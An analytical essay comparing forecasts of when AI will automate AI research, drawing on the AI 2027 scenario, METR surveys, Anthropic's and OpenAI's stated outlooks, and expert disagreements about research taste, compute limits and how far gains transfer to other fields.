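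In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project judged that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. The best score on a standard set of software problems was 74.5% in mid-2025, compared with the scenario's 85%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction. The leading American company was at most about two months ahead of its rivals, rather than the three to nine months in the scenario. AI's effect on research speed was behind schedule, mainly because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025.

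That last judgment now looks too pessimistic. The scenario's multiplier covers only algorithms. If algorithms supply half of all progress, they have to improve about three times as fast as before to double the overall pace, which is the speed-up METR estimated at Anthropic. METR credits AI with about 80% of the speed-up, so without AI, algorithms would be improving about 1.4 times as fast. The multiplier is then 3/1.4, or about 2.1, compared with the scenario's 1.9 for the end of 2026.

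The match could be luck. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of 1.3 or 3, which the same arithmetic converts to multipliers of about 1.4 and 2.8. Anthropic could therefore be nearly a year behind the scenario or slightly ahead of it.

### How the forecasts moved

Even in April 2025, the team did not expect events to move this fast. Kokotajlo considered 2027 the most likely year for an intelligence explosion, but his median was 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by a co-author with a later median, suggests reading the story as an 80th-percentile case for speed.

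In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) made the expected date for full automation of coding three to five years later. The team had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), changes to the model moved the forecast more than new evidence did.

A few months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" forward again, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. An automated coder is well short of a full self-improvement loop, because people might still choose the experiments.

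Forecasters at the company FutureSearch studied the original model before publication and expected slower progress because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. The scenario team's forecasts moved toward theirs during 2025 and then returned to earlier dates. Both groups modeled the same question seriously, yet changing an assumption still moved the answer by years. A median date from any such model should therefore come with an uncertainty of at least several years.

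### Whether people keep setting the direction

In June 2026, Favaro and Clark described three possible futures for Anthropic. In the first, progress stalls, either because more compute and data don't produce good research judgment or because chips and electricity run short. In the second, AI does most of the development while people set directions and judge results. In the third, AI builds its own successors.

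They think the evidence points to the second future. They consider a stall unlikely because every ability Anthropic can measure has so far kept improving along the same kind of curve. But people are still much better than AI at choosing goals, so AI can't yet run the whole loop without them. Progress could still compound with people involved, and a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000.

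This argument gives good reason to expect the second future next, but only weak reason to expect it to last. Favaro and Clark also suggest that research taste may be another ability that AI lacks at first and later acquires, as it did with explaining jokes. If the curves keep rising, the second future could turn into the third unless people decide to stop there.

The second future is also a convenient forecast for a company that sells AI, because in it the product is enormously useful and the customer stays in charge. *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026) quotes Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School, who saw in the essay "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs". That seems fair. Favaro and Clark also say it would be good for the world to have the option of pausing frontier development, which would be unusual in an advertisement. The critics have interests too. DeepLearning.AI, the education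 company that published the article, calls recursive self-improvement distant and strongly opposes a pause.

OpenAI's goals also point to a partial loop. Its chief executive announced two targets in 2025: an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). OpenAI has said it met the first target on time, and it now gives March 2028 as the date for the second. It says the second system will work under human supervision, and that the company doesn't yet know how to reach a full loop safely.

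A target also differs from a forecast because the company that sets it directs money and staff toward meeting it. This makes success more likely, but the company also has a reason to interpret the target generously. OpenAI set these targets and judged whether it had met the first, so outsiders should clearly define the second before 2028.

### What the dates and probabilities refer to

The September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues has 22 authors with unusually varied interests. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks who warn about AI's dangers, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Others work at universities and at research groups that study AI policy. They agreed that an intelligence explosion is plausible enough for governments to prepare for it now. Some would gain influence or funding if governments listened, but the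 paper also proposes mandatory reporting and outside evaluation, which would burden the companies that employ Pachocki and Clark. Their agreement is good evidence that the concern extends well beyond people selling AI, but it isn't independent support for Anthropic's views, because Clark also helped write Anthropic's document.

The paper says AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. It also mentions "tentative extrapolations" in which AI can do projects lasting months by mid-2028. These extend the trend in METR's time horizon, and the date depends heavily on the doubling time assumed. Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours, which is six doublings from a horizon of 16 hours in April 2026. AI would reach this length in October 2027 if the horizon doubled every three months, in April 2028 if it doubled every four months, and in October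 2029 at the older rate of seven months. The model would still fail half the time on tasks of that length, and METR's tasks are tidier than most research.

An earlier survey suggests that automating long projects need not lead to an explosion. In August 2025, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight experts in AI or AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", who have excellent records on general questions. They estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median estimate was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

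The organizers then asked how likely a tripling would be if AI outperformed people at open-ended research projects lasting a month. The superforecasters raised their median to 18%, while the experts' median barely changed, to 20.5%. The experts did think a tripling more likely than not if a panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers. They seem to have seen a large difference between completing a month-long project and doing a researcher's whole job.

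With so few participants, one or two different people could have changed these medians noticeably. The question is also still open, because the last period that could count is 2027 and 2028. Progress over those two years would have to average three times its old pace, for instance twice that pace in the first year and four times in the second. METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic makes this easier to imagine than it was in 2025, although the speed-up was only 1.4-fold when METR included other developers' models.

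Early in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it had advanced so quickly in mathematics.

Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation, but also about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a researcher raised their estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%.

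| Forecast | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| METR survey, experts | AI progress triples in speed for two years before 2029 | 20% |
| METR survey, superforecasters | The same | 8% |
| Redwood Research | AI can do all AI research by the end of 2028 | just under 30% |
| Erdil | An explosion produces AI better than any expert before 2029 | about 20% |

Erdil's 20% is for the most demanding of the three events, so it is high for someone whose median for full automation is 2040. Erdil and the forecasters with shorter timelines may disagree less about the next two years than about what happens if no explosion comes by then. Either a 20% or a 30% chance would give a government good reason to prepare.

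### Where the forecasters disagree

Experts disagree most clearly about research taste. Fifteen of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought AI could already produce plenty of ideas and that the hard part was recognizing the good ones. Another argued that models learn what is typical in their data, whereas the best research ideas are exceptional.

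Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first AI to code better than any person would also be about as good as the best researchers at everything else. If it wasn't, they guessed that people would need about four years to add the missing skills on their own, but only months with AI help. The shorter estimate holds only if faster coding helps to teach AI systems judgment. A researcher at Redwood Research expected that by the end of 2026 AI would manage some easily checked software tasks that take people years or decades, but thought full automation of AI research by 2028 was unlikely. Success at long tasks is therefore weak evidence of judgment if a computer can check each step.

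There is some direct evidence that AI is acquiring research taste. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which models sometimes predicted better than people which research ideas would work. One of the interviewed researchers said such a result would be persuasive if it held in fields the model hadn't trained on. Testing models in those fields would be a much better way to measure taste than looking for another record score in coding.

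Compute matters more if AI does acquire taste. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and that AI uses about 500,000 on a task that takes a researcher one day. If expert-level AI needed no more compute than today's models, OpenAI could have the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. But it would need some of those chips for customers, training and experiments. Eleven of the 25 interviewed researchers raised compute as a limit, and *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes the same objection from Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the company Mechanize. Twenty million researchers would produce an explosion only if they could learn much more from each experiment or find improvements without experiments, and the data on past spending can't show whether they could.

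The forecasters also disagree about how far success in AI research would carry over to other work. Anthropic expects the necessary skills to transfer to the rest of science, though Favaro and Clark point out that any system, however intelligent, would have to wait decades to learn what a drug does over decades. Patel's forecast for every field by 2030 depends on this transfer happening quickly. Mathematics is an encouraging but unusual case, because a biologist, unlike a mathematician, may have to wait months to learn whether an idea works.

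In the survey by METR, this disagreement was far larger than the one about AI progress. The experts' median probabilities for extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, were all above 18%, while the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates when asked to assume that AI progress had become three or ten times faster, but the gap remained. Many experts took such a speed-up to mean that AI could do almost any intellectual work and would transform the economy. The superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to hold it back. To settle that argument, forecasters would need both better measurements of AI research and evidence of how quickly AI changes work outside the laboratory, starting with fields where experiments are slow.
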